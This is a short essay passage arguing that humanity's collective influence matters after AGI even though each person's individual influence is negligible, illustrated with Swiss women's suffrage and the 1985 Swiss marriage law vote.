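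Most people already have little influence. One person is an eight-billionth of humanity, and hardly anyone has noticeably changed the course of history. If humanity's share of influence fell to 1%, an average person's influence would fall from almost nothing to a hundredth of that. They might mind more about losing any chance to rise in society. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that today's differences in power could become permanent even if AI ended poverty.

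But a group's influence can matter to its members even when each member's own influence is negligible. Swiss women gained the federal vote in 1971. In 1985, about 55% of voters approved a marriage law that ended the husband's position as legal head of the family, though surveys suggested that most men had voted against it. The law would probably have failed without women's votes, even though no single woman's vote decided the result.
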